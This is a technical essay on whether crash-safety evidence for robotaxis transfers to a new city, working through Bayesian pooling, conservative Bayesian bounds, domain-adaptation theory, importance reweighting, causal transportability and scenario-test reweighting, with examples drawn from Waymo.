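Four or five cities provide little evidence about how different a sixth could be. For a city with no miles, the top of the 95% range for the injury crash rate is about 0.9 per million miles if the standard deviation between cities is 0.10, and about 2.1 if it is 0.56. Jang's results have the same problem. The prior for the spread between cities had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. After the model was fitted to all 648 crashes, these were 0.38 and 0.29, so the data added almost no information about the spread.

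Operators also choose where to open, and if they begin with easier places, the average crash rate in existing cities will underestimate the rate in later ones. Waymo's injury crash rates don't rise steadily in the order it opened its cities, but five cities are too few to reveal a modest trend. Jang writes in the problem statement that a new city does not come from the same risk distribution as the existing ones.

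In principle, a model can adjust for intersections, rain and night driving, so that only the remaining differences between cities have to be exchangeable. But Jang had only four cities from which to estimate six such effects. Each effect had a prior standard deviation of 0.5 and a posterior standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.47, so most of the adjustment came from the prior.

Using smaller units is more promising. Jang suggests extending the model to map cells, which would give analysts thousands of units to learn from about how crash rates vary between streets. But all the cells in a city share its weather, its traffic laws and many of its drivers, so thousands of cells from five cities would still provide only five examples of how cities differ.

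Analysts can also check how much borrowing a conclusion needs. *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* calls this a tipping-point analysis and says that regulators have accepted it before. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its record there was too short on its own to show that it beats the human benchmark. The other four cities had three such crashes in total. With a flat prior, giving their record just over 2% of its full weight would be enough to reach 95% confidence for Atlanta. Someone could therefore think that the other cities' record is only slightly relevant to Atlanta and still accept the conclusion.

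Defenders of pooling can also point out that any forecast for a new city needs some assumption about how that city relates to the old ones. An insurer has to choose one to set a price, but a regulator has more options, such as waiting for data from local driving or using conservative bounds that don't depend on a single prior.

Snow is harder to account for, because discounting the old records cannot add evidence they lack. Jang's model includes rain and fog but not snow, yet its interval for Denver is the narrowest of the three. If the model had a snow term with the same prior as the other conditions, a one-unit increase in the snow measure would multiply the forecast crash rate by between 0.4 and 2.7. That range would come entirely from the prior, so more Waymo miles in Phoenix would not change it.

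## Using a belief that the new area is no worse

Pooling requires an estimate of how much cities differ, and five cities are barely enough to make one. An assessor may still have good reason to believe something simpler, such as that the new area is no harder to drive in than the old one. The assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much confidence such a belief supports. They state a few beliefs they can defend, consider every prior distribution consistent with them, and report the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives after updating on the data.

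### Two beliefs and a worst case

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, begin with one vehicle in one environment. The assessor sets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate well below the rate p that the vehicle must beat, and states a confidence θ that the vehicle has met the goal. Support for θ can come from simulation, verification of simple safety subsystems, or how often similar systems have proved sound in long use.

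Many priors fit these two beliefs. If the vehicle then drives n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining doubt just above p. The confidence that the true rate is at most p is then

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The doubt is concentrated on rates just above p because a clean record soon rules out much higher rates but takes longest to rule out those that narrowly miss the requirement.

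Suppose human drivers have one fatal event per 100 million miles, the developer aimed for a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor is 90% sure that it succeeded. The formula then gives 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers after 75.5 million miles without a fatality. The classical zero-crash test needs about 300 million miles. Classical confidence limits how often a bad fleet would pass, while Bayesian confidence is a degree of belief about this fleet. Still, the reduction in miles comes entirely from the assessor's 90%. The assessor doesn't have to choose between a flat prior and the Jeffreys prior, but someone still has to justify the 90% and the goal.

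### Proven in use

Engineers have long made informal arguments of this kind, called "proven in use", from one environment to another. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Read strictly, that rule would mean that miles driven in Phoenix don't count as evidence for Denver, or for Phoenix after a software update.

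ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments, and American regulators approve some medical devices as substantially equivalent to existing ones. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object that none of these frameworks specifies how much weight a judgement of equivalence should carry. They write that, in practice, assessors often either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it.

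Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can badly damage reliability but consider this rare, so they would give the old evidence slightly less weight rather than discard it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) is more cautious. It recommends that experts estimate the effect of the change, and warns that uncertainty about this effect often outweighs the old data.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed as a probability the belief that a new system is no worse than the existing one. They noted that the same mathematics should apply when the system stays the same and its environment changes. As a warning, they cited the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5 in the belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and the first Ariane 5 failed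 in 1996.

The belief gives only limited support for the new system's safety. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Even after 10,000 uses of the new system without a failure, its worst-case expected failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000, and more testing cannot lower it. The worst-case rate would be much lower if the assessor were also 50% sure that the old system has no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that possibility for driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

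Littlewood and colleagues also found that an apparently cautious shortcut is optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one. In one example, the worst-case expected rate after 100,000 clean runs is 26 failures per million, while the shortcut gives about 9. Under the shortcut, the new system might be as bad as the old one could have been, which clean runs quickly rule out. The belief that the new system is no worse also allows it to be mediocre, which clean runs take much longer to rule out. An analyst who uses Phoenix's crash-rate distribution as the prior for a city known to be easier makes the same mistake.

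### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the method to one unchanged vehicle in one city, moving from autumn and winter to spring and summer. They describe each season as a probability distribution over scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The vehicle has an unknown probability of failure per random scenario in each season. The assessor holds three beliefs:

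- There is an 80% chance that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is an 80% chance that the summer rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90% chance that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

The 90% reflects the share of adverse scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. The claim is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 in this claim from 200 failure-free summer scenarios alone. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which it levels off. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

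The least favourable prior shows why the gain is limited. It spreads the assessor's belief over four combinations of failure rates.

| Winter rate | Summer rate | Belief before any runs | After 1,000 winter and 200 summer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% |
| Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.1% |
| Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |

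Clean winter runs are evidence against the vehicle being inadequate in both seasons, but not against it being perfect in winter and inadequate in summer. The assessor's 10% doubt allows for that second possibility. Once winter runs have nearly ruled out the first, further clean winter runs add little.

This prior satisfies all three beliefs, yet it gives a confidence of 0.847, not 0.899. With no winter runs, it gives 0.827, not 0.844. A lower bound over all permitted priors cannot be higher than the result for any one of them, so the published confidences appear too high for the stated beliefs. The formula that Salako and colleagues derived for the same three beliefs also gives 0.847. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof of their theorem and refer to earlier papers for a similar one, so the source of the difference is hard to trace. Their exchange rate is more reliable. By the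 2021 formula, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

The formula also shows what happens beyond 1,000 winter runs.

| Clean winter runs, with 200 clean summer runs | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 5,600 | 0.827 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

The first winter success lowers confidence because it rules out a vehicle that always fails in winter but does well in summer. Confidence falls again after about 2,200 runs, because a very long clean record is more likely from a vehicle that never fails in winter than from one that fails once in 10,000 runs. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an excellent record in one place counts against the vehicle in another. They reply that the stated beliefs allow such a prior, and that an assessor who finds it absurd should look for evidence that justifies a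 further belief.

### How much the belief contributes

Salako and colleagues also give an example with two cities and realistic fatality rates. A company has driven 100 million miles in City A without a fatality and wants 95% confidence that its vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers in City B. It is 90% sure that the vehicle meets the hundredfold goal in each city. By their formula, the distance it must drive in City B without a fatality depends on how sure it is that City B is no worse.

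| Confidence that City B is no worse | Miles needed in City B (millions) |
|---|---|
| City A's record ignored | 75.5 |
| 80% or 90% | 88 |
| 95% | 44 |
| 97% | 21 |
| 99% | 0 |

Raising the confidence that the new area is no worse from 90% to 99% removes the need for any local driving, even though the City A record is the same in every row after the first. Few assessors could defend 99% over 95% on judgement alone. Under the worst-case prior, using the record is worse than ignoring it when the confidence is 90% or below.

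The winter example uses failure rates far higher than crash rates. If each scenario were one mile, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 150 times San Francisco's human injury benchmark. The same calculation works at lower rates because the result depends almost entirely on the failure rate multiplied by distance. If the requirement were Atlanta's human rate of 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles, reaching 95% confidence under the same beliefs would take about 7.9 million miles without such a crash and without outside evidence. A clean record from elsewhere, however long, would reduce that distance by at most 1.2 million miles.

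The two-area formulas also assume no failures, but Waymo had 52 injury crashes in Phoenix. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the one-area method to rare failures, but the result then depends on the kind of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives an example with two failures in which one worst-case bound stays at zero however many successes follow. Waymo's data has a mild form of this uncertainty about the kind of failure, because some police reports arrive too late to classify a crash's severity.

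### Where snow breaks the assumption

The move from winter to summer is favourable because summer has fewer of the scenarios known to be hard. A move from Phoenix to Denver in January is unfavourable because Denver has more of them. If snow made up 10% of Denver's driving and everything else matched Phoenix, Denver would be no worse only if the ADS failed in snow no more often than its Phoenix average, and the Phoenix record cannot support that belief.

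The assessor would also need separate evidence, from tests in snow, to be 80% sure that the ADS meets its goal in Denver. In the winter example, an assessor who was at most 80% sure that the new conditions were no worse would get a confidence of 0.765 with the 1,000 old runs and 0.827 without them. So the method doesn't fail in snow if the assessor is honest about the doubt, because the result shows that the old record doesn't help. The prior that seemed absurd is also quite plausible here, since an ADS may be excellent in Phoenix but narrowly inadequate in snow, and a regulator in Denver should worry about that case.

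### Checking the belief

The belief is easiest to check condition by condition, using the exposure mix. Salako and colleagues show that the new area is no worse if the failure rate within each type of situation stays the same and the riskier types become rarer. The fall in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9% supports only the second requirement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no rule for deriving the 90% figure from that fall, but they plan to base it on a measure of how far the two scenario distributions differ.

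Suppose, with invented rates, that the vehicle fails 0.1 times per 1,000 ordinary scenarios and once per 1,000 adverse ones. If 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones are adverse, the overall failure rate is 0.226 per 1,000 in winter and 0.181 in summer. But if adverse summer scenarios were more than 1.5 times as likely to cause a failure as adverse winter ones, perhaps because more cyclists were out in the rain, summer would be worse. An assessor should therefore compare failure rates within each condition, using simulation or supervised driving in the new area, as well as how often each condition occurs.

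Past launches provide another check, since Littlewood and colleagues suggest drawing on how often similar changes made things better. Waymo's injury crash rates were higher in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Atlanta than in Phoenix, and slightly lower in Austin. Chance could explain the differences for San Francisco and Atlanta, but the gap for Los Angeles would arise only about 3% of the time if its true rate were the same as Phoenix's. Nobody had claimed that these cities were easier than Phoenix, but the results don't support 90% as a default. A weaker belief, that a new city has at most twice Phoenix's rate, fits all four observed rates, and an assessor could use it as the constraint instead.

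The assessor can decide in advance how many injury crashes after launch would be enough to abandon the belief. At Phoenix's rate of 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet would have seven or more in its first 5 million miles only about 2% of the time, so seven would be a reasonable limit. This limit would catch only large errors, because even at twice Phoenix's rate, a fleet would reach it within 5 million miles only about a third of the time.

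## Mathematical conditions for transfer between domains

So far, assessors have relied on their own judgement to conclude that a new area is no worse than the old one. Machine-learning theorists have studied a closely related problem: what can be proved about a predictor's errors on data from one source if it does well on data from another. If assessors could measure how similar two operating areas are, a theorem might replace some of their judgement.

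### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It concerns predictors that give yes-or-no answers, such as a network that decides whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. The designer chooses the network h from a family of possible predictors. Apart from sampling error, every h in the family satisfies

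target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ

Suppose the source is Phoenix and the target is Denver. The source error is how often h is wrong in Phoenix, where people have checked its answers.

D measures how much the sensor inputs differ between the two cities, without using the correct answers. Any two predictors in the family disagree at some rate in each city, and D is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce. Differences that don't affect the output of any predictor in the family, such as the lettering on shop signs, add nothing to D.

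λ belongs to the single predictor with the lowest combined error in the two cities, and is the sum of its two error rates. It is large when the same input calls for different answers. If flashing headlights meant "go ahead" in one city and "I'm coming through" in the other, no single predictor could read the signal correctly in both without knowing where it was.

The bound follows from comparing h with the best shared predictor, h*. In Denver, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher in Denver than in Phoenix, and in Phoenix they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h in Denver is therefore at most its error in Phoenix plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* in the two cities. If the network's error in Phoenix is 2%, D is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, it is wrong at most 8% of the time in Denver.

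Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the target area, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a predictor from elsewhere. Estimating D requires only unlabelled inputs. The analyst mixes inputs from both cities and trains a classifier to tell which city each came from. The total variation distance, which is never smaller than D, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this distance as exactly twice the best possible classifier's advantage over guessing, so if that classifier is 55% accurate, the distance is 0.10.

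But any trained classifier gives only a lower limit on this distance, because a better one might find more differences, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this problem. When they tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, using book or DVD reviews to predict whether clothing reviews were positive, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound guaranteed no better accuracy than chance. The error did rise with the distance, so the measure could still help rank source cities, much as Jang's learned similarity scores do.

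### Why the bound is so weak for crashes

If each mile is one input and a crash is an error, an ADS that crashes once per million miles in the source area has an error rate of 0.000001. That is close to Waymo's injury crash rate across its five cities. If D is 0.01 and λ is zero, the guaranteed upper limit on the target area's crash rate is 0.010001 per mile, or about one crash per 100 miles. That limit is about 10,000 times the source area's rate and about 1,500 times the human injury benchmark in San Francisco.

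The guarantee is weak because a distance of 0.01 allows 1% of target miles to fall in conditions that hardly occur in the source area, and the theorem must hold even for an ADS that crashes on every one of those miles. D would have to be at most one in a million to keep the guarantee within a factor of two of the record. The theorem's sampling-error formula implies that estimating D that precisely with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 quadrillion unlabelled samples from each area, even if every predictor in the family were a threshold on one measurement. One sample for every metre Waymo has driven without a human driver would provide about 0.04% of that number.

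The distance can be large even without a change of city. Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi compared real road-test logs from different weeks with the same software version. Their classifier identified the week correctly 53.4% of the time, which puts the distance at at least about 0.07. The event they measured occurred in about 1.1% of scenarios, so the bound's allowance for a change of week alone was about six times the event rate.

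A cap on the ADS's failure rate in any condition makes the guarantee much stronger. If the failure rate within each condition stays the same, the added term is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the failure rate in the worst condition. With a distance of 0.01 and a cap of 50 crashes per million miles, the guaranteed maximum falls from about 10,000 to 1.5 crashes per million miles. The assessor has to justify the cap, including for conditions in which the ADS has never driven.

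*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a similar bound, in which the probability of an unsafe state after a change of context is at most the old probability plus L times the size of the change, where L measures how sensitive safety is to context. The lemma takes L as given. For an ADS that crashes once in a million miles, the bound would be useful only if L were shown to be tiny.

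### Reweighting the source record

If two areas differ only in how often each driving condition occurs, an analyst can correct for the difference with importance weighting, which multiplies each source mile by its condition's share of target miles divided by that condition's share of source miles. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) gives two requirements for this method. Outcomes within each condition must be equally likely in both areas, and every condition in the target area must also occur in the source area. A fleet from Phoenix fails the second requirement if the target area has snow, because snow's share of source miles is zero and its weight is therefore undefined.

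Suppose downpours make up 0.1% of 100 million source miles and 5% of target miles. The crash rates here are invented.

| Condition | Source miles (millions) | Share of target miles | Weight | True crash rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downpour | 0.1 | 5% | 50 | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 99.9 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Large weights make the record less informative, because a few miles decide the result. Maia Polo and Vicente measure the loss by the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. As a share of all miles, this is

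1 / (0.05² / 0.001 + 0.95² / 0.999) = 0.29

The 100 million source miles therefore count as about 29 million. This is still too high for crashes, because the formula ignores the higher crash risk in downpours, the heavily weighted condition. The true target rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5.0 = 0.725 crashes per million miles. The expected number of crashes in 100,000 miles of downpour is 0.5, so there is a 61% chance of none. In that case, the weighted estimate would be about 0.48, lower than the unadjusted source rate of 0.50, although the target area is more dangerous. With one downpour crash, the estimate would be about 0.98. Allowing for the higher risk, the 100 million source miles are as informative as 5.6 million miles driven in the target area.

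Reweighting can be less accurate than leaving the rate unadjusted. Lu and colleagues prove that it reduces the average squared error only if the square of the bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. In this example, that takes more than about 256 million source miles. With fewer miles, an assessor might still prefer the weighted estimate, because the unadjusted rate is known to err in the dangerous direction.

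Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature can lower the population version of the effective sample size but never raise it. If four independent conditions each had the shares in this example, 100 million source miles would count as about 0.75 million. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of features before weighting, which is sensible as long as the remaining features explain the differences in crash rate.

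The theory is also incomplete for very large weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose an operator has its full Phoenix record and a winter of camera footage from Denver, recorded by a car with a human driver. The footage shows what the ADS would see in Denver but not whether it would crash. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined what a learning algorithm can do with this kind of evidence. They considered three assumptions:

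- The inputs in the two places are close, as measured by the distance in the bound.
- Some single predictor in the family does well in both places.
- The correct answer for a given input is the same in both places, which is covariate shift.

The first two conditions together are enough for success. Covariate shift with only one of those two is not enough for any algorithm, however much data it has.

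The proof constructs two target worlds that look identical to the learner. In driving terms, the ADS would handle every snowy junction in one version of Denver and fail at every one in the other. The Phoenix record and the Denver footage are the same in both, so any method must reach the same conclusion about both, and that conclusion will be wrong for one of them. Under the theorem, in one of the two worlds, the learner has a probability of at least one half of being wrong on at least half of the target cases.

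Covariate shift, the assumption that a given input has the same answer in both domains, adds little when the domains share no inputs, because it then holds trivially. In one of their examples, the source inputs are the odd-numbered points on a line and the target inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Every source point has the answer 0 and every target point the answer 1. No simple predictor can tell the two sets apart, so the distance between them is tiny, and covariate shift holds even though the answers are opposite. The same problem arises with camera images, because no frame from Denver is identical to any frame from Phoenix. The assumption has content only after someone groups scenes into categories that occur in both cities, and grouping can hide a difference in risk.

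Ben-David and Luu's group also compared two tasks that had the same source data and the same unlabelled target inputs, but opposite correct answers for the target. In the first task, reweighting turned a predictor that was wrong on every target case into one that was almost always right, while in the second it turned a predictor that was right on every target case into one that was almost always wrong.

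These are worst cases, and real failures probably vary more smoothly with conditions than the odd and even points do. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings where unlabelled target data provably reduces the number of labelled source examples needed. But even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

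Operators can avoid the impossibility by collecting outcomes in the target area, usually with a supervisor in the car. As these outcomes accumulate, source data matters less. In "A theory of learning from different domains" (2010), the best mix of source and target examples gives source data no weight once there are enough labelled target examples. With values chosen to resemble the paper's product-review experiment, the threshold is 3,130, and beyond it using even unlimited source data makes the bound worse. Under partial pooling, by contrast, the weight on other cities' data shrinks but never reaches zero.

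### Marking what differs between two places

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In their theory of transportability, the analyst states assumptions about which causal mechanisms differ between two populations, then uses them to determine whether an experimental result from one can be carried over to the other.

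In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measured a treatment's effect in each age group, and the analyst wants to estimate its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the analyst can average the Los Angeles effects, weighted by New York's age shares. This is the exposure-mix calculation with ages in place of driving conditions.

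Whether to reweight can depend on why a recorded variable differs between domains. Suppose a fleet's logs record wiper use instead of rain, and the wipers run twice as often in the target city. The analyst should reweight if it rains twice as much there, but reweighting would introduce an error if the wipers are just more sensitive. Pearl and Bareinboim show with a similar case, in which language skills stand in for age, that an analyst cannot tell the two explanations apart from the recorded data.

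The analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and adds a marker pointing to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two places. Leaving out a marker assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. The simple reweighting formula works if the analyst has measured a set of background conditions that, when held fixed, block every path from the markers to the outcome. For a robotaxi, the treatment is letting the ADS drive and the outcome is a crash.

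| What differs between the cities | What to measure in the target area | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| How often it rains | Rainfall | Crash rates in rain and on dry roads |
| How often other drivers cut in ahead of the ADS | Cut-ins per mile while the ADS drives | Crash rate per cut-in |
| How local drivers behave, in ways nobody records | The crash rate itself | Nothing for the conditions affected |

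Cut-ins need different treatment from rain because the ADS influences them. If it leaves long gaps, more drivers may move in front of it, so counting cut-ins around human-driven cars in Denver would not be enough. The analyst needs the cut-in frequency with the ADS driving, which a supervised pilot can provide. Crashes are much rarer, so the rate of crashes per cut-in comes from the source record. Pearl and Bareinboim see the main strength of their formulas as showing which quantities an investigator must measure in each place and which need no measurement.

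*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure for deciding whether a result can be transferred, given a causal diagram that marks where the two populations may differ, and gives examples in which it cannot. Later work extends the theory to several source populations, whose combined data can sometimes answer a question that data from any one of them could not. This extension is relevant to an operator with records from five cities.

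The impossibility results still apply to this method, because the diagram comes from the analyst's knowledge and data alone cannot confirm it. Pearl and Bareinboim also leave out measurement error, small samples and uncertainty about the diagram itself, and omitting small samples is a serious problem for crash data. But the diagram shows where each assumption applies, so an engineer who thinks Denver's drivers brake differently can point to the missing marker.

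### What an assessor can use

For rare events, the weights give a more useful bound than the distance. If no condition is more than k times as common in the target area as in the source area, and each condition has the same failure rate in both areas, the target failure rate is at most k times the source rate. In the downpour example, k is 50, so an ADS that crashes once in a million miles in the source area would crash at most once in 20,000 miles in the target area. The added-distance bound would allow about one crash in 20 miles.

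Smaller values of k could support a real decision. Waymo's combined injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, so with a k of 2 its rate in a new city would be at most about 1.35, or about 1.6 using the top of the 95% interval for its rate. Both bounds are below the human benchmark in each of its five cities, the lowest of which is 1.95. The assessor would still need a complete list of the conditions that affect crashes, which Abrecht and colleagues consider practically impossible. If a condition occurs in the new city but never in the source area, k is unbounded.

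*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes testable learning under distribution shift, in which an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data and must either produce a predictor with low error or reject the target sample. A regulator could reasonably want the same option to refuse when a new city looks too different from those where the safety evidence was collected.

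The ADS itself can also decline to continue. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a system that imitates an expert and stops when it meets unfamiliar dynamics. The paper bounds the system's stopping rate in a new environment by roughly its old rate plus the total variation distance and some sampling terms. An added 0.01 matters much less for stops than for crashes, because abandoning an extra 1% of trips is only a nuisance, provided the robotaxi can stop somewhere safe.

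Among the 2026 bounds, the conservative Bayesian one from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues best handles the very low failure rates in driving, because it replaces a measured distance with a belief that the new setting is no worse. None of these results can detect a change in risk when the inputs look the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of models that answer only when they are confident enough, explains that comparing input distributions gives no corrective signal in that case. In its tests, monitoring detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes. If local drivers reacted differently to the ADS in scenes that looked just like those in Phoenix, the operator would have to learn this from what happened on the new city's roads.

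## Reweighting scenario tests to a new city's traffic

Road records contain little evidence about rare situations because fleets seldom encounter them. In a simulator or on a test track, testers can create these situations as often as they need, for example by having pedestrians step out from between parked cars. But a test suite full of jaywalkers and red-light runners doesn't resemble any city's traffic, so its crash count must be weighted by how often each scenario occurs in the new city before it can be used to predict a crash rate there.

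The analyst first divides driving into scenario types, such as a car cutting in or an oncoming car turning left across the ADS's path. Testers then run many versions of each type, with different speeds and gaps, in simulation, on a track or by replaying road logs, and record how often the ADS crashes. Next, a car with a human at the wheel drives around the new city and logs how often each type occurs. Finally, the analyst multiplies each type's crash probability by its frequency and adds the products. Zhao and colleagues write the sum as

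θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ

Here θ is the probability of failure in a random scenario, θᵢ is the probability of failure in a scenario of type i, and Opᵢ is that type's share of real driving. This is the exposure-mix identity with scenario types as the conditions. Without the weights, a count of failed tests is a poor measure of risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. An operator could fix many faults this rare and hardly lower its crash rate.

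### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. The source frequencies come from a long record, so the example treats them as exact. The target frequencies come from a pilot of 100,000 miles.

| Scenario type | Simulated crashes | Source: encounters per million miles | Target: encounters in the pilot | Source: crashes per million miles | Target: crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
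| Car ahead brakes hard | 5 in 100,000 runs | 2,000 | 300 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Car cuts in | 5 in 50,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Oncoming car turns left across path | 10 in 10,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian steps out mid-block | 20 in 10,000 | 20 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Driver runs a red light | 20 in 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The ADS drives the same way in both cities, but its predicted crash rate is 73% higher in the target area. Pedestrians account for 0.26 of the 0.36 increase. The source fleet would hit a pedestrian in this way only about once in 25 million miles, so the weakness would barely show in its road record. Reweighting the test results makes it visible before any driverless car arrives, and also shows how much a fix would reduce the crash rate. Halving the probability of a crash with a pedestrian would cut the target rate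 from 0.85 to 0.70, but the source rate only from 0.49 to 0.47. Tests on a snow-covered track could likewise give a first estimate for a condition missing from the source record.

Every count in the table has chance error. One red-light runner in 100,000 miles is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true frequency anywhere from 0.25 to 56 per million miles, so that row could contribute anywhere from almost nothing to 0.56 crashes per million miles. Combining the intervals for all the counts puts the total between roughly 0.6 and 1.5 crashes per million miles. If the analyst knew the frequency of red-light runners exactly, the top of the range would fall to about 1.3.

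More simulation would not help much with that row, because the pilot's data is what limits the estimate. Measuring the frequency to within 20% takes about 96 encounters, or 9.6 million miles at the pilot's rate, which is more than Waymo's published record in Atlanta. Cameras at junctions would be a cheaper way to count red-light runners.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, tested Waymo's software on fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, between 2008 and 2017. They identified 107 crashes, had usable records for 91, and kept 72. They excluded crashes that involved vehicles such as motorcycles and trucks, and crashes on roads that had no suitable map or a speed limit above 45 mph.

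An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each crash began without knowing the client or the purpose. The Waymo team then replaced one human driver at a time with its software, ran each case five times, and kept the worst result. The other road user never braked or swerved, which made most of the tests harder than reality.

The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the initiator, the party whose unexpected move started the sequence. It replaced the responder, the party who had to react, in 39 simulations.

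| Crash type, Waymo as responder | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Front-to-rear | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the four less severe crashes, another driver turned left in front of the Waymo at the last moment.

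The overall 82% success rate depends on Chandler's mix of crashes. In a city where pedestrians made up half of the responder cases instead of a quarter, with the other types in the same proportions, the overall rate would be 88%. That figure assumes a 100% success rate for pedestrian cases, but ten successes in ten are also compatible with a true rate of only 74%, which would lower the city's overall rate to 75%.

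Crash mixes differ even within one metropolitan area. Scanlon and colleagues found that, among fatal crashes from 2010 to 2018, Chandler had a larger share of cross-traffic crashes than the rest of the Phoenix area. The Phoenix area had larger shares of crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals than the rest of the country, and a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes. They call the choice between national and local crash data the "ODD dilemma". A national sample is large but may not match the area, while a local one matches it but can miss crash types that have not yet happened there.

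The Chandler percentages give the share of human fatal crashes that the ADS would avoid, but the table in the worked example uses the probability of a crash in each encounter, so they can't be entered directly. An analyst could instead multiply the new city's human crash rate for each crash type by the share the ADS fails to avoid. Police records already contain the human crashes, so this method requires no pilot. It leaves out any crash that a human would have avoided and the ADS would not, and Scanlon and colleagues warn that their cases may not represent the crashes an ADS would have. Every reconstructed case with a recorded road surface was on a dry road, and each crash was reconstructed only once.

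### When the weights are unnecessary

Waymo's main scenario programme, which it used before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, does not weight its scenarios. It aims to check competence in the kinds of conflict that an ODD contains, not to estimate an overall crash rate (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*). The tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts. In each group of similar scenarios, the ADS has to do about as well as, or better than, a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict.

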